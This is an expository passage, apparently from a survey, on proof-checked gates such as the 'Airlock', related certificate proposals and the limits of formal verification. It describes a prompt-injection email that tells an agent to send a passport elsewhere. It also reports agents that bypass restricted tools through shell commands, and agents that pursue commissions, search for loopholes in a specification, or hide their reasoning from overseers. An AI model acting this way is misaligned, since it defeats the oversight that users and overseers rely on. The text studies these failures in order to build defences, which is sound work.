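Next, the agent requests a rating for Hotel Aurora, receives an 8, and tries to book the hotel for the first night at up to 900 euros, including fees. It has committed no money so far. If the booking fails, no new hotel appears in the records. If it succeeds, the commitments rise to 900 euros, the new hotel has a sufficient rating, and the passport has not been sent anywhere. All three clauses hold in either case. The proof is one line of Lean that splits the obligation into cases and proves each by calculation.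 The checker accepts it, and the Airlock makes the booking.

Later, the agent downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, with a request to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. This is a prompt injection, text planted to redirect any AI model that reads it. The agent tries to obey, but it can't prove the obligation because the address doesn't belong to the consulate, so the passport isn't sent. The Airlock doesn't need to detect that the email is fake or that the agent is seeking a commission. But it can't prevent harm that the clauses allow, so a hijacked agent could still spend nearly all of the 2,000 euros on one night in a hotel rated 7.

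The agent can write the proofs itself, use Lean's automation, or pass the obligation to another AI model that specialises in proofs. Budget checks like the one above are routine to prove. Harder obligations may take a long time, and no general method can settle all of them, so some safe calls will never run.

### What happens while the agent works

The state may change while the agent is writing its proof. Meanwhile, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step, which reads the state and then waits, corrects something or closes the contract. Each request specifies the view that the agent relied on and the number of control steps that may pass before the call runs. The proof must cover every state that this many steps could lead to. Allowing more steps gives the agent more time but means it has to prove more.

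The control step must also keep the clauses true if the agent does nothing. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 100 euros. The bill stands at 80 euros, the jobs cost up to 20 euros an hour, and shutting them down takes up to half an hour. A clause that only capped the bill at 100 euros would be too weak, since it would allow a bill of 99 euros with the jobs still running and no time to stop them. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore include the cost of shutting down in the clause:

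*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*,

where *b* is the bill, *r* the hourly rate, *h* the number of hours that a shutdown takes and *B* the budget. The left side is now 80 + 10 = 90 euros, so the clause holds. If the control step waited another hour before shutting down the jobs, the bill could reach 80 + 30 = 110 euros. It therefore can't wait that long, and stops the jobs instead.

### Why the clauses always hold

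The central result, Theorem 1, is that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract to its end, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. Ciliberto and colleagues prove it from four assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | Every statement that the checker accepts is true in the chosen logic. | The agent "proves" that an unrated hotel has a rating of 8. |
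| A2, coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that a real call can pass through. | A booking adds a fee that the model leaves out, and the recorded spending passes 2,000 euros. |
| A3, initialization and control | The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and it preserves the clauses from then on. | The contract starts with 2,100 euros already committed. |
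| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock runs one operation at a time, records the state after each, and runs exactly the call that the proof covers, at most once. | The agent sends a proof for one hotel and then swaps in another. |

The proof goes through the operations one by one. The first is a control step, and by A3 it can start the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. For any later operation, we assume that the clauses hold when it begins.

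If the operation is a control step, then by A3 every state in its model satisfies the clauses. If it is a tool call, the checker must have accepted a proof of the obligation for this exact call (A4), so the obligation is true (A1). The obligation also applies to the real state, because the call begins either in the state behind the agent's view or in one that the permitted number of control steps can produce from it. Every state in the call's model therefore satisfies the clauses.

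In both cases, the real operation passes only through states in the model (A2), so the clauses hold from beginning to end. The next operation begins in the state where this one ended, and the same argument applies to it.

This reasoning doesn't depend on why the agent made a request or how it found the proof. A less capable agent may fail to prove that a safe call is safe, but greater capability doesn't help an agent get an unsafe call through. The theorem does depend on the checker, since a bug in it could break A1. The Airlock can reduce this risk by requiring several independent checkers to accept each proof, because only one of them then needs to be sound.

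### From the records to the world

Theorem 1 is about the facts the contract tracks, such as recorded spending, but the family cares about the money that leaves its account. Ciliberto and colleagues connect the two with three more assumptions, which they call fidelity, adequacy and isolation.

Fidelity (A5) requires the records to remain a correct description of the world. For payments, the Airlock can achieve this with a ledger. Before it sends an instruction to the payment provider, it enters the maximum amount in the ledger, and it never removes an entry. If the provider respects the limit in each instruction, then every payment satisfies

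amount charged ≤ limit in the instruction ≤ amount in the ledger.

Adding up the payments shows that the family pays at most the ledger's total, which the budget clause caps at 2,000 euros. The Airlock has to make the entry before it gets a receipt, because otherwise the provider could already have taken money that the records didn't show. The argument also relies on the provider to respect its limits, which a proof about the Airlock can't guarantee.

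Fidelity also depends on what a record means. "The hotel confirmed the booking" stays true if the hotel later cancels, but "the hotel is holding a room" becomes false. If the agency is to be paid only for rooms that are still reserved, the contract needs a commitment from the hotel to hold them until an agreed time.

Adequacy (A6) requires that the world be safe, in a sense the parties have also defined formally, whenever the records satisfy the clauses and describe the world correctly. For the budget, this follows by arithmetic. The definition of "safe" may still be wrong, and so may the goal. Suppose a contract asks for a flight and a hotel but never says that both must be for the same city and the same days. The agent could meet every clause with a flight to one city and a room in another. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI models could look for such cases and show them to the parties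 before they sign, but they have not tested the idea.

Isolation (A7) requires the agent to act only through calls that the Airlock runs. If the agent also had the password to the payment account, it could spend money without a ledger entry. Withholding the password is better than adding everything the agent might do to the model of every tool, because each model would then include overspending and the agent could never prove that any call was safe. Without the password, the tools behave the same way whichever agent uses them, so the overseer can assess them once and later switch agents.

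Many current agents are poorly isolated. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents bypassed restricted file tools by running ordinary shell commands. Information can also leak when the AI model runs on an outside company's servers, because that company receives everything the agent reads, even though the Airlock checks every tool call.

Establishing all this from scratch for each contract would take a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues package tools, models and proofs into reusable modules. A payment module, for example, can serve contracts with different budgets. Anyone combining it with a booking module has to check that neither interferes with the other in a way the proofs don't cover. Some assumptions will remain unproved, and the parties can record who is responsible for each one or agree to accept the risk.

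If all seven assumptions hold, the guarantee extends to the real world and to every agent, including a malicious one. The theorems and a formalisation in Lean support this claim. Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to later work. They propose measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and what the whole system costs. An evaluation should also count completed tasks, because otherwise a gate that rejected every call would appear to work perfectly.

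### One call at a time or a whole plan

A proof about a whole plan has to allow for everything that might happen along the way. A travel agent doesn't know in advance which hotels have rooms, what they charge or how the expert will rate them. If it proves one call at a time, it can wait for each answer before deciding what to do next.

Under assumption A3, the control step can keep the clauses true from any state that satisfies them, if necessary by closing the contract. An approved call therefore never makes a violation inevitable, and approval doesn't require looking further ahead. Without A3, a harmless action could make later harm unavoidable.

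But Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its task. If the agent books a 1,900-euro room for the first night, it satisfies all three clauses but has only 100 euros left for the other two nights. The parties could add a clause that reserves 400 euros for each night not yet booked. This would block the 1,900-euro room and still allow the 900-euro one, though the agent might not find a suitable room for 400 euros later. Even a proof about the whole plan could guarantee success only if the world model included firm commitments about rooms and prices.

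### Checking proofs or applying rules

A policy engine applies fixed rules to each call to decide whether it may run, sometimes with the help of an SMT solver. For example, FORGE (Palumbo et al., 2026) applies its rules to the history of an agent's actions and to facts from outside. The agent doesn't have to prove anything, but whoever writes the rules has to make sure they permit only safe calls.

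Ciliberto and colleagues consider a rule that caps each night of the trip at 600 euros. This keeps three nights within the budget of 2,000 euros, but it rejects a plan with one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which costs only 1,900. They also prove that an agent that can find the proofs can do everything under the Airlock that it could do under a safe policy engine, because every call that a safe rule permits has a true obligation. The reverse doesn't always hold, because some contracts are so expressive that no program can decide every obligation. Any safe policy engine must then reject some calls whose obligations are true. The Airlock avoids this limit because it only checks the proofs that agents find.

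The hotel example understates what policy engines can do. An engine that kept a running total could allow the 900-euro room by checking that the total stays within 2,000 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that an engine can apply the exact rule if someone has worked out that rule and a program can decide it. For a simple clause like the budget, the main benefit of the Airlock is that it derives the condition from the contract, so nobody has to write a separate rule and show that it is safe. A policy engine, however, never blocks a safe call because the agent ran out of time to find a proof. Which design lets agents do more useful work depends on how often they need calls that are safe but too complicated for a fixed rule, and nobody has measured this yet for the Airlock.

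### Logical proofs about whole sessions

Several other proposals from 2026 attach a "proof" or "certificate" to an agent's actions, but these words mean quite different things in different proposals. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) uses them for logical proofs in Lean, as Ciliberto and colleagues do. An action certificate contains the state before an action, the action and the state afterwards. It also contains proofs that a precondition held before the action, that a postcondition held after it, and that the action leads from the first state to the second. A trajectory certificate covers a whole session by proving that each action starts in the state where the previous one ended.

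To validate a certificate, an auditor has Lean's kernel check it and then lists the axioms it depends on. The list matters because Lean lets authors fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which acts as an axiom that can prove anything.

A valid trajectory certificate shows an overseer that every action in the session met its written conditions, provided the recorded states are correct. The conditions must be simple enough for a program to decide, such as "the file is in this folder", so the gate can evaluate them itself and the agent only has to propose an action. The design is therefore similar to a policy engine that produces proofs of its decisions. The gate checks the precondition before the action runs, but it can complete the certificate only afterward, because the certificate includes the resulting state.

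Koomullil tested the gate on file-handling tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the agent. The model refused more than 95% of the prompts designed to trick it into unsafe actions, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into its sessions. The gate blocked 12 of them (67%), short of the 95% target. A list of forbidden command patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate but destructive actions.

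The written conditions permitted all six unsafe actions that got through. Five were deletions within a limit of five. The other moved a recently changed file, and the condition for moving files didn't restrict by age. The misses therefore came from incomplete conditions, since the gate worked as designed. That cause is clear, although the exact rates mean little with only 18 hand-picked actions.

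### Short cryptographic proofs

A logical proof may be long, and checking it may require data that the agent's owner wants to keep private. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes short cryptographic proofs that an action complies with a policy. The method first translates the policy into an expression that equals 0 if the policy is satisfied and is positive otherwise. An equation *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is 0.

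Suppose the passport is document 7, the consulate is recipient 1 and the embassy is recipient 2. The policy "send only the passport, and only to the consulate or the embassy" becomes

(*d* − 7)² + (*r* − 1)²(*r* − 2)² = 0,

where *d* is the document and *r* the recipient. Sending the passport to recipient 3 gives 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, so it violates the policy.

A cryptographic proof system then lets the agent show that the expression equals 0 without revealing every value in it. The certificate contains the proof, the action, some public data, and identifiers for the policy and the proof system's settings. The overseer can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation, and can conclude that some private data exists for which the action satisfies the policy. The public data must tie the private data to something real, such as a statement signed by a bank. Otherwise the agent could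 invent an account balance that satisfies the policy.

This conclusion also depends on cryptographic assumptions, and a false proof still has a small chance of passing. A bug in the program that translates the policy could make a valid proof meaningless. Gabbay provides the mathematics of the translation and a format for certificates, but no deployed system and no measurements of how long agents would take to produce the proofs.

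### Audit records

In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) uses "proof" to mean a record that an auditor can examine later. Wang proposes a common record format for companies that run agents on several platforms, each with its own logs. The system decides whether an action may proceed, opens a record, notes what the agent assumed, waits for human approval if the policy requires it, and adds the outcome. It also keeps records of blocked actions. The records show where data went and whether the agent used a company or personal account.

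An auditor can "replay" a record by recomputing the decision without running the action again. The system repeats the risk assessment using the stored data, compares the result and the policy with the originals, and reports differences or missing evidence. An overseer could learn who allowed the agent to send the passport, to whom, and on what grounds. The record would not prove that sending it was safe or complied with any formal specification.

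Wang tested the system on 96 cases, made by running 24 scenarios on four kinds of platform. It chose the expected response (allow, simulate first, ask for approval or block) in every case, while a set of fixed rules did so in 58%. Wang has not published the scenarios or the system's exact thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how hard the test was. When Wang removed the component that protects the integrity of the records, the system made the same decisions, but none of the records passed the stability check.

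The records also depend on what each platform reports. In the test, they contained an average of 52% of the expected reports, partly because some platforms send information only after an action has run. Wang's format therefore labels each approval by whether it could have stopped the action. The label "observe only" means that the system could not have guaranteed a stop, even if the record shows that a person approved the action.

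## What a formal specification leaves out

Suppose the "external drive" in the archive example is really a second partition of the same ageing disk. The agent plans to copy the archive there, then delete the original to free 20 gigabytes on the main partition. The checker correctly accepts the plan because the fact "backed up" is true before the deletion. The agent carries out the plan, and a month later the disk fails and the archive is lost. The person wanted the archive to survive, but the formal statement required only a second copy.

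Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a proof can establish what people care about. They were discussing ordinary programs, but most of their arguments apply to an agent's plans with little change.

### Early arguments against program verification

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain the proof to colleagues, put it in their own words, use the result elsewhere, and find errors along the way. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. A formal proof about a program gets no such attention, because it is long and shallow and nobody wants to read it. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an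 automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take the message on faith, and they predicted that no verifier would ever return it for a real system.

That prediction was wrong. A version of seL4, the core of an operating system, had been verified by 2009. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, about a third of the ratio in the imagined example. Nobody has to read the whole proof, because Isabelle's kernel checks it. People still have to examine the kernel and the statement it checks the proof of, but both are far shorter than the proof.

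Two other objections in the 1979 paper have held up better. The first is that people's wishes are informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal, and no proof can cover it. The second is that agreement between a program and its specification is good evidence only if the two have independent origins, and in practice programmers who find a mismatch adjust either one until they match. This matters even more with agents, because an agent that may edit the specification whenever a proof fails will eventually have a proof, but that proof will be very little evidence that the program does what people wanted.

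De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people remove a system's safety margins because they believe it can't fail. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. Similarly, someone whose agent needs a certificate for every deletion might stop keeping their own backups.

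Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, denied that verification could fully guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and logic alone can't guarantee what a physical process will do. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter in reply, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, accepts the argument only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the moon. The developers of seL4 still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, how it works with other software, and whether its functions do what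 people intended.

Fetzer is right that a certificate about a plan can't rule out a faulty memory chip. But in the archive example the computer carried out both commands correctly, and the mistake was in the description of the drive.

### Programs, models and the world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers hadn't anticipated. Smith (1985) discussed the incident in *The Limits of Correctness* and concluded that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

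Smith's reason is that a program deals with the world through a model, which includes some details and leaves out the rest. The designers write both the program and its specification in the model's terms, and a proof of correctness shows that the two agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency", because the proof doesn't compare the model with the world. The warning system could have met its specification even if the specification left out the moon.

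Even a tiny specification can fail to capture what people want. Smith considers a program that takes a number *C* and has to return two numbers *A* and *B* with *A* × *B* = *C*. Someone enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program is provably correct, so the specification has to change, but a new version that excludes 1 as an answer still allows −1 and −14.

Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because it also runs inside the model. When a checker simulates "copy, delete" for the archive, it uses the world model's description of the drive, so it can't detect an error in that description. Smith thought that only experience with the real system could test a model, and nobody could risk that kind of test with nuclear weapons. Agents' tools are easier to test. An overseer can have an agent copy a file to the drive, unplug the drive, and see whether the file is still on the computer.

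People also reason from partial models, and Smith doesn't claim that they escape these limits. But the people who assessed the 1960 alarm could use facts that the program's model left out, such as that the warning system was new and that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith also acknowledges that some subjects are much easier to model than others, with warehouse inventories an easy case and negotiations a hard one. A file system is closer to the inventory, while a family holiday has elements of both.

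### From a requirement to a specification

In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out what else must be true for a correct program to have its intended effect. Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the software that controls the turnstile can't detect people entering. It receives a signal when somebody inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Its specification can therefore mention only coins, pushes and the lock, although the zoo's requirement is about people.

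Two facts about the turnstile close this gap. Every entry needs a push of its own, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. Suppose the software locks the barrier whenever the number of pushes has reached the number of coins. If the lock closes quickly enough after each push, then

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins,

and nobody gets in free. The software is responsible only for pushes ≤ coins. The other inequality, entries ≤ pushes, depends on how the turnstile is built. If visitors can climb over the barrier, some will enter without paying even though the software does exactly what its specification requires.

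Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, puts the general rule as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

Here *R* is the requirement, *S* is the specification of the machine, and *E* is a set of facts about its surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows logically from *E* and *S*. A certificate can prove that *R* follows, but it can't prove that *E* is true, because the proof takes *E* as a premise. It also can't show that *R* is what people want. The fidelity and adequacy assumptions in the travel contract address the same two problems.

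For the archive, *R* is that the archive survives, and *S* is that the delete tool runs only after the copy tool has reported success. *E* then has to include that the drive is a separate device, that a report of success means a complete copy, and that the drive will keep working. There are several ways for such an argument to go wrong:

| Gap | In the archive example |
|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Nobody wrote down that the copy must survive a disk failure. |
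| Vague term | Nobody settled whether a copy on the same disk counts as a backup. |
| False assumption | The world model lists each partition as a separate device. |
| Unrepresented effect | The world model has no facts about wear, so it can't express that an hour of copying may finish off a failing disk. |

### Missing requirements and incomplete contracts

Smith imagines a buyer who orders a refrigerator from an outside supplier. The contract requires an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power use of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below 100 dollars and half a cubic metre of space. It doesn't rule out a refrigerator that flings projectiles at anyone who opens the door. The contract can also be too strict, since a customer could put a hot toaster inside and complain that the temperature was out of range. Adding clauses helps, but the buyer relies on hundreds of properties without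 thinking of them.

Economists and legal scholars call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are unavoidably incomplete in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) says this is mainly because a complete contract would have to specify the right action for every possible state of the world, and nobody can list all those states.

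Contracts between people work anyway, because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. Suppose a hotel confirms a booking but has no running water that week. The family could tell a human travel agent that any sensible person would have asked about the water, and a court might agree. The Airlock would count the night as booked, because the travel contract requires only a confirmed booking and a rating of at least 7. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill gaps in its instructions as people do. An agent with that ability might avoid the hotel even if no clause required running water. The formal contract would then set a minimum, and the family would depend on the agent's judgement for everything beyond it.

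### Vague terms

A word can be clear in conversation but too ambiguous for a specification. Jackson's example is "flight" in airline software, where it isn't obvious whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes that share a busy shuttle service are flying one flight or two. Jackson recommends starting from events that people can recognise reliably, such as a plane taking off or landing, and defining other terms from them. A "trip", for instance, can be a take-off together with the same plane's next landing. The starting terms still need ordinary-language rules for recognising them, and no such rule covers every case. "*x* is the mother of *y*" leaves open whether adoptive mothers count. "*x* is the genetic mother of *y*" is clearer, but it excludes adoptive mothers, so it is the wrong rule for a school that needs to know whom to call.

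The same method works fairly well for backups. One could define a backup as a file with identical contents on a device that still works when the computer's own disk is removed. "Harm" is much harder to define, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether somebody was harmed. If an agent deletes an embarrassing photograph from a shared folder, the person in the picture may be grateful and the photographer furious. A formal definition has to classify each such case as harm or not. The certificate then proves that the plan causes no harm under that definition, but the photographer may define harm differently.

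### False assumptions and missing effects

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in a thunderstorm at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, killing two people. Ladkin recounts the accident in an analysis of the plane's braking system. A plane should use reverse thrust only on the ground, and the software used the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels to determine whether the A320 had landed. These are good signs on a dry runway. At Warsaw the runway was wet and the wheels didn't turn as expected, so the software blocked reverse thrust when the plane was already on the ground. The software met its specification, but the specification rested on the false premise that the wheels would turn as expected whenever the plane was on the ground.

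A tool's report can also mean something different from what people assume. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an indicator appeared to show that a valve was shut when it was open. Jackson explains that the indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Agents often rely on similar signals. For example, a copy tool may report success once the operating system has accepted the data, before the drive has stored it. A world model that translates "success" into "backed up" contains the same mistake.

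An engineer can test an assumption that is written into the model, such as "drive E is a separate device". An effect that the model leaves out is harder to find, because there is no statement to test. The 1960 warning system, for example, had no false written assumption about the moon for an engineer to catch.

STRIPS makes such omissions more dangerous because any fact that an action doesn't add or delete stays as it was. Suppose the copy tool overwrites last month's backup, but whoever wrote the world model forgot to list that backup's existence among the facts that copying deletes. The model then implies that the old backup still exists, and a later proof may rely on that false fact.

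A model that starts out correct can become wrong. Jackson points out that installing a system changes its surroundings, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict, and that human habits are a notorious case. For example, a model of an office might correctly assume that staff keep their own copies of important files, but they may stop once an agent manages the files for them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

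Some researchers accept that specifications and world models are difficult to write, but propose writing them anyway for AI systems that could do serious damage. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out the best-known version of this idea. ARIA, the British government research agency where Dalrymple then worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach.

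A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It covers uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and also uncertainty that they can't.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.
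- The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof, or it can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The travel contract has the same structure on a small scale. Its tool models are the world model, its clauses are the specification, and its checker is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues have much larger systems in mind and want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety.

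Their main argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence. Testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Even a good test record is only reliable while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car that completes a million safe miles probably has a low failure rate, but that rate may rise if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

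Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers with better theories later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. De Millo and colleagues had used bridges to argue almost the opposite, that engineers build reliable structures without logically proving that they will stand. The two claims are compatible. Bridge engineers calculate loads from a model, and they also measure their materials, add safety margins and inspect the result. The history of bridges supports using mathematical models, but it doesn't show that a proof can replace the other precautions.

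### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing tool, criticised the programme in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that it moves the problem without solving it, because people can't rely on the proof until they are convinced that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

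Hatfield-Dodds's most effective example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each product is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write the world model. He thinks the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

He also objects that AI models, with their billions of parameters, are far too large for verification tools. This is a serious problem for proving facts about the model itself, but it doesn't affect certificates for plans, which concern the proposed actions and not the model's parameters.

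The objection about moving the problem is stronger, but moving a problem can be useful. Engineers can test a written world model of a computer's file tools line by line, reuse it for every agent that has the same tools, and correct it after an accident. An overseer who judges each plan separately has to guess the tools' effects every time. For DNA, moving the problem to the world model doesn't help, because nobody can solve it there. The value of a world model therefore depends on how well people understand the part of the world it describes, and there are several ways to require less of it.

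One option is to prove a narrower property. A DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. This proof requires no new biology, but it doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. Similarly, a proof that an agent changes nothing on a disk outside one folder is easier to trust than a proof that it never does any harm, but it doesn't rule out harm inside the folder.

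Another method is to make the world model conservative by including outcomes that may never occur, as the travel contract's tool models can. A cautious model of the copy tool would include the possibility that the "external" drive is on the same disk. The agent then couldn't prove that deleting the original is safe until it had evidence that the drive was a separate device. This method blocks some safe plans, and it covers only possibilities that the model can describe. The designers of the 1960 system could have allowed for an "echo of unknown origin" without thinking of the moon, but they would still have had to realise that some echoes might not come from missiles.

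### Putting a number on the risk

A third answer is to prove that harm is unlikely instead of proving that it is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two components that each fail with probability at most 1/*n*. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is at most 1/*n*². Suppose any disk has a 1% chance of failing within a year. With the archive on two separate disks, the chance of losing both copies is

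0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. If both copies are on partitions of the same disk, it is 1 in 100. A checker can confirm the multiplication, but independence is a premise, and it is false in exactly the case that destroyed the archive.

The chance that the world model is wrong also limits how much a proof can achieve. Let *ε* be the proven bound on the probability of harm if the model is right, and let *δ* be the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

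probability of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 1%, the bound is slightly above 1%. A better proof would hardly change it, so the effort should go into improving the model. No proof supplies *δ*, so people have to estimate it from tests, past failures and their own judgement. For a new kind of system, the estimate may be little more than a guess.

### Judgements as recorded inputs

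Some questions are hard to define formally but easy enough for a person to answer. The travel contract, for example, uses the expert's recorded ratings to determine what counts as a "pleasant hotel". In the archive example, a person could look at the computer and confirm that the drive is a separate device. A panel could decide whether a planned email would harm someone, and the specification could require the panel's approval.

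The result is only as reliable as the rater's judgement. If the rater misjudges a hotel, the certificate will still be valid, but the family will have an unpleasant stay. However, the record shows which judgement the plan relied on and who made it, and the rater can be asked a much narrower question than "Is this plan safe?" A person who would approve a long list of commands without reading them may well answer carefully when asked about a single drive.

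In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for the whole process, with the verifier checking the answer and a human checking the question. How well this works depends on the length of the specification. The one for the archive takes a minute to read, but De Millo and colleagues mention a payroll program for the French national railway that had to handle more than 3,000 rates of pay. Someone asked to approve a specification of that size is in much the same position as a user clicking through permission prompts. An AI model could write or summarise the specification, but its translation errors would then add to the risk.

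Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, since any single one may be inadequate. A plan would have to satisfy one rule about copies, another about devices and perhaps a third about what the user can still open afterwards. This catches a gap if at least one rule covers it, but not if everyone who wrote the rules made the same assumption about the drive.

### What a certificate shows about the agent's reasoning

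As with the Airlock, a checker's verdict is the same whether the agent found its plan by careful reasoning, by luck or while trying to cheat. An agent can also give a sensible explanation of an unsafe plan. Checking a claim is therefore a separate task from checking the reasoning behind it.

The certificate gives no information about motive. Suppose one agent books Hotel Aurora because the family will like it, and another books the same room because the hotel pays a commission. Both send the same call, so the same proof works for both. The difference may not matter for this booking, but it could matter a great deal for the next one if the second agent finds a worse hotel that also has a rating of 7 and pays a higher commission.

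The certificate also doesn't show how the agent chose what to submit. If forty hotels satisfy the contract, the agent decides which one the family gets. It can also leave out a cheaper option or never propose a useful action. If the choice matters, the contract can require a comparison, such as a proof that no hotel in the agent's search results has a higher rating at a lower price. The agent might then run a narrow search, so the contract would need a clause about the search too.

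This freedom matters more when an agent can make repeated attempts. A sound checker will reject a false proof however many times the agent tries, but the agent can also search through a million plans for one that satisfies the specification and defeats its purpose. More capable agents will be better at this search, so the gaps described above become more dangerous as agents improve, if they have any reason to look for them. Rejected attempts can give an overseer some warning. For example, repeated attempts to send a passport to an unknown address are evidence about the agent that the overseer couldn't get from accepted certificates.

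An overseer can also read the agent's written reasoning, where the agent may state its motive or mention a loophole. But a model may solve a hard problem without visible reasoning, or control what its reasoning shows. This doesn't weaken a certificate, because the checker doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning. For example, it can check a proof that the agent stays within 2,000 euros even if the agent writes down no reasoning.

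Questions that the proof does not cover are harder to answer without the agent's written reasoning. An agent that reasons openly might write that the second partition is on the same disk but that the rules allow it, and a person who read this could stop the deletion. If the agent does not write this down, the overseer sees only a valid certificate, and the archive is safe only if someone thought to require separate devices in the specification.

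## What verified compilers and proof-carrying code showed

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. A faulty translation can introduce errors into a correct program, and hardly anybody reads the output to catch them. Researchers have attached proofs to compiled code since the 1990s, so compilers offer a much longer record of certificate checking than AI agents do.

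### Proof-carrying code

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has access to all of the computer's memory. Applications can run faster if the kernel executes some of their code directly, but a mistake in that code could crash the computer or expose another user's data. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had each application send its code with a proof that the code was safe. The following year, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the theory in more detail. The application is the code producer, the kernel is the code consumer, and they proceed as follows:

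1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for what each instruction may do, axioms that proofs may use, and a precondition, which describes the state in which the consumer will start the code.
2. A program called a verification-condition generator goes through the code and computes a formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
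4. The consumer computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula. If it does, the code runs without further checks.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a tag and a data word for each user. The user's code may read both, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The kernel starts the code with the tag's address in r0, one of the registers where the processor holds the numbers it is working on. The data word's address is 8 bytes higher. The code below adds 1 to the data word if the tag is not 0. The generator works backward from the last instruction, so the table reads from the bottom up.

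| Step | Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set r1 to r0 + 8. | r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable. If the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not 0, r0 + 8 is writable. |
| 2 | Load the data at r0 + 8 into r0. | As in step 3, and r0 + 8 is readable. |
| 3 | Load the tag at r1 − 8 into r2. | r1 − 8 is readable. If the word there is not 0, r1 is writable. |
| 4 | Add 1 to r0. | If r2 is not 0, r1 is writable. |
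| 5 | If r2 is 0, skip step 6. | If r2 is not 0, r1 is writable. |
| 6 | Write r0 to address r1. | r1 is writable. |

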